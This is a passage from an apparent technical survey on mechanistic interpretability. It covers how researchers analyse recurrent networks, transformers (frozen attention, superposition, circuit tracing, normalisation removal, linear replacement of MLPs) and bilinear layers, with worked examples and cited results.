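With J and K taken from the nearest fixed point, the linear approximation predicts the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulate over a whole review, and the linearised network classifies much worse than the original. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. On the IMDB film reviews, logistic regression on word counts reached 88.5% accuracy and beat all four recurrent networks, including the LSTM at 86.9%.

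So a non-linear network can behave almost linearly in the region of its state space where it operates. Judging by the scores, this one probably did so because counting words nearly solves the task. The finding is therefore weaker evidence that a network with a harder task would do the same.

However, counting cannot deal with "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied this problem in a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a relative of the LSTM with two gates and a single state vector. They measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes the matrix K, and thus the effect of the word that follows. Most words change it very little, but "not", "never" and "very" change it a lot. These words push the state off the line, and it returns over the next 5 to 10 words. A single plane accounts for 96%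 of the variance in these displacements. When they removed this plane from the state at every step, the network still added up sentiment but no longer handled context properly.

They described the change in K by a formula that multiplies state and input:

K(h) = K₀ + Σ ((h − h\*)·m_p) A_p,

with a fixed direction m_p and a fixed matrix A_p in each term. One term captured 83% of the variation across these modifying words, two captured 96% and three captured 98%. For any one word x, K(h)x is an affine function of the state. In this approximation, then, "good" regains an effect of its own, consisting of a constant push and a small matrix, as in an input-dependent linear cell. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added the effects of 400 modifying words, and of the beginning and end of a review, to a simple word-count model. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%.

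Researchers still use fixed points to interpret recurrent networks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reviews work that extends the analysis from two classes to N, replacing the line with a simplex of N − 1 dimensions (a triangle for three classes). *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) notes that plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs often develop the same arrangement of fixed points, but calls a full understanding of their dynamics an open problem.

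### Units that carry grammatical number

Language modelling requires more than counting. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia. They set one unit at a time to zero and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy". Here "car" is an agreement attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

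Removing unit 776 cut accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor from 92% to 48%, roughly chance. Removing unit 988 cut accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor from 87% to 54%. Each unit mattered only for subjects of one number, and no other single unit had a comparable effect.

When the subject arrives, these units' forget gates clear the old contents and their input gates let the new number in. The forget gates then stay near 1 and the input gates stay low until the verb, which protects the stored number from the attractor. Lakretz and colleagues traced this timing to another unit, 1150, which is active from the subject to the verb, even across an embedded clause. Its weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0 far more strongly than other units' weights do. Words have no fixed effect because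 the gates depend on the state, but here the researchers could read the mechanism behind that dependence from the weights.

They explained a circuit of three units out of 1,300. Ten other units track whether the latest noun is singular or plural, and the team left how these interact with the main circuit to later work. The activity of the remaining units that carried information about syntax was not easy to interpret.

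More recent work has read larger structures, though only in part. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a representation in the network's hidden state that predicts its moves in this box-pushing puzzle about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained how the network builds such plans. Certain channels of the hidden state mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. The weights between these channels extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and can also prune its last few steps so that an alternative emerges.

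Other attempts to interpret LSTMs have been less successful. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) applied two standard projection methods to a 64-unit LSTM that models how materials deform. The hidden state seemed to mix stress with changes in the material's microstructure, but the analysis could not characterise the mixture.

### Extracting an automaton

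In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) set out to replace the whole network with a finite automaton. They used Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987), which learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether particular strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails.

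Running a trained network on a string shows whether the network accepts it. Checking whether a proposed automaton matches the network is harder, and the undecidability results rule out a general method for ReLU networks. Weiss and colleagues approximate the check by dividing the network's state space into regions and treating each region as a state of a second automaton. When the two automata classify a string differently, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits a region in two and repeats the comparison. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but agreement between the automata does not prove that either matches the network.

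The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for every GRU trained on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small artificial languages. In a larger test, it recovered the exact target language within 30 seconds for 36 of 54 GRUs and LSTMs trained on random regular languages.

The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But it could not produce a usable automaton for this network. After almost three minutes, it proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. The method gives a short description when the network has learned a language that has one, and otherwise mainly reveals that something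 is wrong.

### Storage by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored every token in the same space and marked each token's position by the size of its vector. This is an exception to the assumption behind many tools for reading networks that each concept corresponds to a direction in the state space.

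Suppose the vectors for tokens a and b are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each new token is added at a tenth of the previous token's scale. The sequence b, a, b becomes (0, 1) + (0.1, 0) + (0, 0.01) = (0.1, 1.01). The largest component gives the first token, b. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.1, 0.01), which gives a, and subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), which gives the last b. The last token affects only the hundredths digit of each number, and no linear score with a threshold can pick out that digit.

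To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to swap one stored token for another by editing the state. In the 64-unit networks, this worked 87% of the time when the edit rescaled the token's vector according to its position, and never when it assumed a separate set of directions for each position. Neither linear probes nor small non-linear networks that predicted all the tokens at once could decode the stored sequence. Only probes that removed the tokens one by one succeeded. The networks with 512 or 1,024 units did use separate directions for each position, and the team did not test LSTMs or realistic tasks, so it is unclear how common this kind of storage is.

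In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, which suggested that each token was entering at a smaller scale than the one before. A cell can also store tokens at different scales without gates. For example, a fixed-matrix cell that divides its old state by ten before adding each new token does this, though with the latest token largest. A linear probe would fail there for the same reason.

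## What softmax, activations and normalisation hide in a transformer

A transformer only adds to its memory, whereas an LSTM uses activation functions to rewrite its memory at every step. Each attention layer and MLP in a transformer reads each token's running vector, known as the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream is unusual because no activation function acts on it directly. The non-linear steps all happen in the branches that read from the stream, so researchers can often deal with softmax, activation functions and normalisation one at a time.

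### Softmax and frozen attention

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the tokens' values are 1 and 0, the output is 0.88. If all the input vectors are then doubled, without normalisation, Q and K both double, so the scores grow fourfold to 8 and 0, and the weights become 0.9997 and 0.0003. The values double to 2 and 0, so the output is 1.999. A linear layer would have doubled the output to 1.76.

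If we hold the weights at 0.88 and 0.12, doubling the values simply doubles the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running a model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and fixing them on the second. They mostly study small transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs, and they set normalisation aside. In such a model, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and we can multiply out its matrices. With one attention layer, the scores for the token after position i are

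```
scores(i) = U E x(i)  +  Σ a(i,j) · U O V E x(j)
```

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions j up to i. E turns a token into a vector, U turns a vector into a score for every possible next token, V and O are a head's value and output matrices, and a(i,j) is the fixed attention weight.

Each term is a path through the network. The first goes straight from the current token to the prediction, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The other terms contain the product U O V E, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which lists how much attending to one token raises the score of another. A second table for each head gives the attention scores before the softmax. Elhage and colleagues concluded from these tables that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy earlier tokens.

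The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. One table determines whether "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and the other determines what the head predicts from "keep", so the head cannot match the preposition to the noun.

But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. No algorithm remains to be discovered, but the tables contain far more than anyone can keep in mind.

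Fixing the attention weights hides little in a one-layer model, because the second table shows where each head attends. It hides more with two layers, because the first layer can change where the second attends. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next, which requires an earlier head to have marked each token with the one before it. The paths still multiply out (two layers of 12 heads give 1 direct path, 24 through one head and 144 through two), and they show what the induction head copied, but not why it attended there.

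### Activation functions and superposition

Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLPs. A likely reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being a plural noun. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that whether superposition benefits a model depends on an activation function.

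The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one number to store them in. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then estimates x₁ as h and x₂ as −h.

```
features      stored h     linear readout     readout with ReLU
(1, 0)            1           (1, -1)               (1, 0)
(0, 1)           -1           (-1, 1)               (0, 1)
(1, 1)            0           (0, 0)                (0, 0)
```

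The linear readout gives the absent feature an incorrect negative value. The ReLU sets this value to zero, so the network makes mistakes only when both features are present.

Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and that its size when present is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Leaving constant terms aside, a network that stores x₁ and ignores x₂ has an average squared error of p/3. Storing both with a linear readout gives 2p/3, which is twice the error however rare the features are. Storing both with the ReLU gives p²/3. If p is 5%, this is a twentieth of the error from ignoring x₂.

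In the main experiment, networks had to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into 5 numbers and reconstruct them. The linear network always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. An otherwise identical network with a ReLU at the end did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features also formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

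Superposition makes a layer hard to read because a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results from toy networks apply to real ones. Both toy networks store their features linearly and apply the ReLU only when reading them out. A network with no activation functions in its state could therefore still gain from superposition if its readout is non-linear.

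Activation functions also help interpretation in one respect. If a layer has none, we can rotate its vectors and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing what the network computes, so we have no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. An activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which at least makes it sensible to ask what one neuron does.

### Circuit tracing

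In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic combine frozen attention with a method for working around superposition. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a much larger set of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold, and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises active features, so only about a hundred are active for any one token, out of up to 10 million for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

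With the transcoder in place of all its MLPs, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The team chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so that easy cases would not inflate the figure. This match rate is too low for explaining a particular output, so for each prompt they study, they correct the transcoder's errors and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The output then matches the original exactly.

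Everything between one feature and the next is now a fixed matrix, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions, each the activity of an earlier feature multiplied by a constant. The only non-linearity left is each feature's own threshold. Ameisen and colleagues draw the contributions as a graph. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour the right letter in the right position.

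The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, about 80% of the input to important nodes came from features or tokens rather than errors, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. The graphs are worse for unusual prompts. In one attempt to get malware from the model using scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

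An exact match on one prompt is also weak evidence about mechanism, because the corrections guarantee it. A better test is to change some features and see whether the replacement model and the original respond alike. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors make the sizes of the effects wrong even when their directions are roughly right. The cross-layer transcoder can also shorten a computation. For one prompt about Copenhagen, using a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model works through such a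 chain.

Frozen attention causes a different gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) fills in part of the gap. Before the softmax, an attention score is the dot product of a linear function of one position and a linear function of another. If we write each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so the team looked at the pairs with the largest contributions. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the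 relevant heads seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from these heads' score calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

This explains the attention scores but not the softmax. The softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low. Finding out why they scored low still takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoder with features of the residual stream, which made it practical to see what each head contributed, but as a result the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear.

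### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales the whole vector at once, so each component's effect depends on what the others add to the residual stream. Suppose a simple version divides a vector by its length, and one head adds (3, 0) to the stream while another adds (0, 4). The total, (3, 4), has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Without the second head, the total would be (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The second head therefore lowers the first coordinate by 0.4, even though it adds nothing to that coordinate. An analysis that keeps the divisor fixed at 5 misses this effect.

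Researchers make this approximation routinely, for instance in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component contributes to the final scores. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, these estimates differed from the true direct effects by 49% on average.

Baroni and colleagues then avoided the problem by removing normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) had already done this for the smallest. They replaced the divisor with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once damages the model irreparably, so they replaced one normalisation step at a time and trained the model a little after each. An extra training penalty kept the vectors at different positions similar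 in size, so that a fixed divisor would suit them all.

Removing normalisation raised the loss slightly. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability it gives to the correct next token. On held-out text of the kind used for the additional training, the loss was between 0.014 and 0.067 higher than in models that had the same amount of additional training but kept normalisation. Training for longer did not close the gap, so normalisation seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

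The largest model did much worse on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, where its average loss rose from 2.44 to 130. Its median loss hardly changed, so a very small number of texts must have caused nearly all of the increase. The problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out texts containing tokens that never occur in the additional training data. A fixed divisor can't shrink an unusually long vector, which may be why rare tokens raised the loss so much.

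Without normalisation, direct logit attribution is exact. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an internal value for another. Researchers had expected removing normalisation to make it more accurate, but it did not improve significantly, so most of its error probably comes from the attention layers and MLPs. The experiments covered only GPT-2, and current models still use normalisation.

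### Exact linear maps for a single text

Golden's locally linear maps fix all of these non-linear factors at once and cover six families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The method produces one matrix per input token for each text, and adding up the matrix products reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but a few directions account for most of its effect. When the input was "The bridge out of Marin is the", these directions corresponded to words like "bridge" and "Marin" in the input and to the predicted word, "most", in the output.

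Such accuracy follows from how Golden rewrites the functions and does not mean that language models are almost linear. For example, the activation function z·σ(z) multiplies a number z by a gate σ(z). At z = 2 the gate is 0.88, and fixing it at that value gives the linear function 0.88z.

```
z                          2       2.1      -2
z·σ(z)                   1.76     1.87    -0.24
0.88z                    1.76     1.85    -1.76
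```

The two functions agree at z = 2 but not at nearby values. If z increases to 2.1, the linear version underestimates the change in output because it ignores the change in the gate. Golden likewise notes that the match does not extend to nearby inputs. The ordinary matrix of derivatives does predict the effect of very small changes to the input, but multiplying it by the input does not give the model's output. Golden's matrices can show how a model combined the words of one text, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if we changed one of the words.

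### How much non-linearity the MLPs use

A more direct approach is to replace an MLP with a single matrix and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) recorded each MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the best affine map from inputs to outputs, and replaced the MLP with that map. The table shows how much replacing one layer's MLP raised perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. Pythia is a family of open research models.

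| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 23 of 24 | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 of 36 | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 5 of 12 | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 6 of 24 | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 6 of 16 | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 of 32 | +1.9% | +513.2% |

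In the two models where Balogh tested every layer, most single replacements did little damage, but replacing the first layer of Pythia-2.8B severely damaged the model. Balogh attributes the difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families to their design. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP in each block, while Pythia runs the two in parallel, which may leave the MLP to do more of the non-linear computation.

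Replacing an MLP with a linear map may barely raise perplexity even if the MLP itself is not close to linear. As Balogh acknowledges, each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so if that output is small, the layer as a whole will look linear. Replacing several MLPs together can also raise perplexity by much more than the individual increases suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most about 2.5%. If these increases merely multiplied, replacing all twelve would raise it by at most about 34%, but it rose by 246%. Balogh fitted each map to inputs from the original network, and errors in the lower layers probably give the upper layers different inputs. Further training reduced the increase to 72%.

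The control experiment doesn't support Balogh's further claim that some of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs actively harm the model. Balogh bases the claim on the model improving after four MLPs were replaced with matrices and the rest of the network was trained further. With the same amount of training, perplexity fell by 14.8% in the unmodified model and by 13.5% in the model with four fixed matrices. It fell by 17.3% in a third version, but that version kept the original MLPs and learned how to mix their outputs with those of the matrices.

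Early results suggested that function words, such as "the", and content words differ in whether they need the non-linear part of an MLP, but this split did not hold up. A fixed division between words that always need it and words that never do would have made interpretation easier. For layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh listed 221 tokens on which the matrix did noticeably worse than the MLP on average. Of the 149 that also appeared in a different set of Wikipedia articles, the matrix still did noticeably worse on only 47, and it did better than the MLP on 40. The performance gap for each token had a correlation of only 0.04 between the two sets. A regression on 13 properties of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the gap.

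Balogh concludes that the need for non-linearity depends on context, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against word identity as the explanation. In the last layer, a classifier given only what the context had added to the residual stream scored 0.605 at predicting where the MLP was needed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the token scored 0.567. Neither is much use for predicting whether a single word needs the MLP. Linear replacement does little harm overall because the harm is close to zero at most positions and large at a few.

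All of these models were trained with activation functions, so their other layers may have come to rely on them. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch with softmax attention but linear MLPs, and compared them with transformers that use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The table gives their loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

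| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MLPs | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| GELU MLPs | 4.00 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

At 12 layers, the difference of 0.17 means perplexity is about 19% higher without the activation function. The 12-layer network with linear MLPs did slightly worse than the 4-layer network with GELUs. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, 4-layer networks predicted 60.8% of tokens correctly with linear MLPs and 65.1% with GELUs.

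The exact shape of the activation function mattered less. Teney and colleagues also learned the function during training, and the best one lowered the 12-layer model's loss from 3.72 to 3.68. But on small algorithmic tasks such as addition, the choice of function strongly affected how quickly and reliably the networks learned.

These networks are tiny by current standards, with at most 162 million parameters, and the gap might change with scale. They kept softmax and normalisation, so they show how much a transformer can do with non-linear attention alone. Linear MLPs are the most drastic substitute because they remove both multiplication and the activation function, whereas a bilinear layer removes only the activation function.

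## Bilinear layers: products in place of activation functions

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

In a transformer's MLP, a third matrix maps the products back to the residual stream. The result is the SwiGLU layer of Llama 3 without its activation function. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) credits the idea to Yann Dauphin and colleagues, who attributed it to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton.

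Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The weights are the same for every input vector, so the layer is linear in these products. It is not linear in the input itself, because doubling the input quadruples the output.

One such product is enough to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If −1 stands for true and 1 for false, exclusive-or is x₁x₂. No affine map f can compute it. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same midpoint, (0, 0), as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so f must have the same average on both pairs, but exclusive-or averages 1 on the first pair and −1 on the second. Adding a threshold to the affine map would not help, because f(0, 0) would have to lie on both sides of the threshold. The even-or-odd recurrent cell relies on the same multiplication, carried out over successive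 time steps.

### One symmetric matrix per output

Output a of the layer is the product of two weighted sums, which multiplies out to

g(x)ₐ = Σ W(a,i) V(a,j) xᵢ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. The coefficients W(a,i)V(a,j) form a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. To study a particular direction in the output space, such as the one that raises the score of a certain word, we add up the outputs' coefficients in the proportions that the direction specifies. This leaves a single matrix Q, and the output in that direction is xᵀQx.

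Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, we can replace Q(i,j) and Q(j,i) with their average without changing the output. Q is then symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ and perpendicular eigenvectors e of length 1, and

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on the input along one direction only. For exclusive-or, the two factors are x₁ and x₂, which gives:

```
coefficients = ( 0  1 )     symmetric Q = (  0   1/2 )
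               ( 0  0 )                   ( 1/2   0  )

eigenvalue  1/2 with eigenvector (1,  1)/√2:   first term  =  (x1 + x2)²/4
eigenvalue -1/2 with eigenvector (1, -1)/√2:   second term = -(x1 - x2)²/4

input          (1, 1)    (1, -1)    (-1, 1)    (-1, -1)
first term        1         0          0           1
second term       0        -1         -1           0
sum               1        -1         -1           1
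```

Another layer could compute the two squares separately and add them. Its W and V would be quite different, but its symmetric matrix would be the same Q. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when they have the same symmetric matrix for every output, so the function determines these matrices, much as it determines a minimal automaton.

A bilinear layer without constant terms gives the same output for x and −x. Appending a 1 to the input fixes this, because the products then include 1·x₁, 1·x₂ and so on, which are linear terms.

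### Interactions in pairs

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that bilinear layers are easier to analyse than ordinary MLPs, but did not test this on trained networks. We can think of either kind of layer as a matrix whose outputs are rescaled by a vector m(x). With a ReLU, each entry of m(x) is one or zero, and the only general way to find out which is to run the layer. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Wx, a linear function of the input.

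Features in a bilinear layer therefore interact only in pairs. If the input is a sum of several features, the output is a sum of one term for each pair (including each feature with itself), and a pair's term doesn't depend on which other features are present. A ReLU layer can combine more than two features at once. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is 1 when all three are 1, and 0 otherwise. No sum of pairwise terms equals this function, so a single bilinear layer can't compute it, but two in a row can.

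Sharkey also extended the path analysis of Elhage and colleagues to include MLPs. In a one-layer transformer with 12 heads and fixed attention weights, the MLP's input is a sum of 13 paths. A bilinear MLP therefore contributes 169 terms, each a product of two paths with its own fixed tensor.

### Eigenvectors of trained networks

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied the method to real networks, starting with handwritten-digit classifiers that had a single bilinear layer. For each digit, they took the direction that raises its score and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The leading eigenvectors were also similar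 across networks trained from different random starts, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that keeping just 10 eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

The images were this clear only when the team added random noise to the training data. Without it, some eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. The team used these eigenvectors to design patterns confined to the edge of an image that made the network misread the digit.

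Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a task from a public interpretability challenge. The task is to label an image "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and contestants had to work out this rule from a trained network. The bilinear network had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the hidden target. The input's similarity to the eigenvector is squared, so the negative also counts as a match. However, the method does not work on the challenge's original network, so it does not solve the challenge as set.

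Language models are harder to analyse because their middle layers have no obvious output directions. The team therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's vectors as sums of a few features from a large set, on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs. In a 6-layer model trained on TinyStories, they found an output feature that activates at words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its matrix multiplies features for negation by features that favour a negative next word. So if the context made "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer makes "good" more likely.

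The eigenvectors with the two largest eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, have nearly the same structure as the exclusive-or example. A sentiment feature alone contributes equally to both squares, which cancel, but together with a negation it contributes mainly to the positive square. Where the output feature was active, predictions from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with its activity.

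Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also ran a broader test on three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75, again counting only positions where the feature was active. The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one set of runs, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The simple structure therefore depends partly on which features are chosen, and choosing them requires data as well as weights.

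### The cost in performance

The interpretability of bilinear models would matter less if they performed much worse than ordinary ones. Two studies compared different MLPs in transformers of the same size, trained to fill in missing stretches of web text, and the table gives their final loss. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) used models with 223 million parameters. Shazeer's models had the same number of layers and the same width.

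| | ReLU | GELU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 1.677 | 1.679 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Fedus and colleagues | 1.838 | 1.838 | 1.798 | 1.789 |

The bilinear models had 3% to 4% better perplexity than those with ReLU or GELU and about 1% worse perplexity than those with SwiGLU. The studies are not fully independent, since Shazeer took part in both. The bilinear model did not outperform the ReLU model in translation from English to German, scoring 26.53 against 26.62 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

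By contrast, the linear MLPs of Teney and colleagues, which have neither activation functions nor products, did much worse than GELU MLPs. An MLP apparently needs some non-linearity, but a product is enough. It is unclear why products work so well. Shazeer jokingly credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

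More recent comparisons also show bilinear layers performing slightly worse than SwiGLU or equally well. On TinyStories, Pearce and colleagues found that a SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but that the two were about equal after the same training time. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, found practically no difference between the two MLPs in models with about 500 million parameters.

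It may also be possible to convert existing models to bilinear layers. SwiGLU's activation function is z·σ(βz) with β = 1, and at β = 0 it becomes z/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same training with β kept at 1, and the gap was still shrinking. All these models are small by current standards, so the effect on a large model's loss is unknown.

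### Deeper stacks

Composing two bilinear layers gives a polynomial of degree 4 rather than another bilinear layer, because the second layer multiplies together the products from the first. The degree doubles with every further layer and can reach 4,096 after 12 layers. The polynomial therefore grows with depth, whereas composing square matrices gives a matrix of the same size.

The number of eigenvectors also multiplies across layers. In a two-layer network of width 300, each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer. Each of those is an output direction for the first layer and has 300 eigenvectors there, which makes 90,000 per digit. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg doubt that this decomposition would be useful for very large models or for realistic ones with attention.

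*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this explosion by working out, for each layer, which directions matter most in the network as a whole. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of layers, but with the fourth power of their width. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, bilinear networks with one to four layers classified 83.8% to 86.5% of the digits correctly, compared with 85.7% to 88.0% for ReLU networks and 23% for a linear model. The three-layer bilinear network kept its accuracy after about 70% of its dimensions were discarded.

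That network was also easier to interpret than its depth suggests. In its first two layers, products with the appended 1 made up about 90% of the weights by size, so these layers were close to linear and most of the nonlinear computation happened in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to have more complicated interactions across layers, which would be harder to interpret.

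### Attention and normalisation

Replacing the MLPs with bilinear layers leaves the softmax in attention, which Pearce and colleagues kept in their language models. Bilinear attention removes the softmax by computing two tables of attention scores and multiplying them entry by entry. The layer's output is then a polynomial of degree 5. Riggs found that a 500-million-parameter model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data than a standard model to reach the same loss. The bilinear model also had about 10% more parameters. Smaller bilinear models did much worse than their standard counterparts, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax. Riggs's estimate of the overall effect ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

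Dooms and colleagues normalise by dividing by an average, which they can fold into a neighbouring matrix after training. Riggs's models also normalise the vectors that produce the attention scores, so a small part of each model is still not a polynomial.

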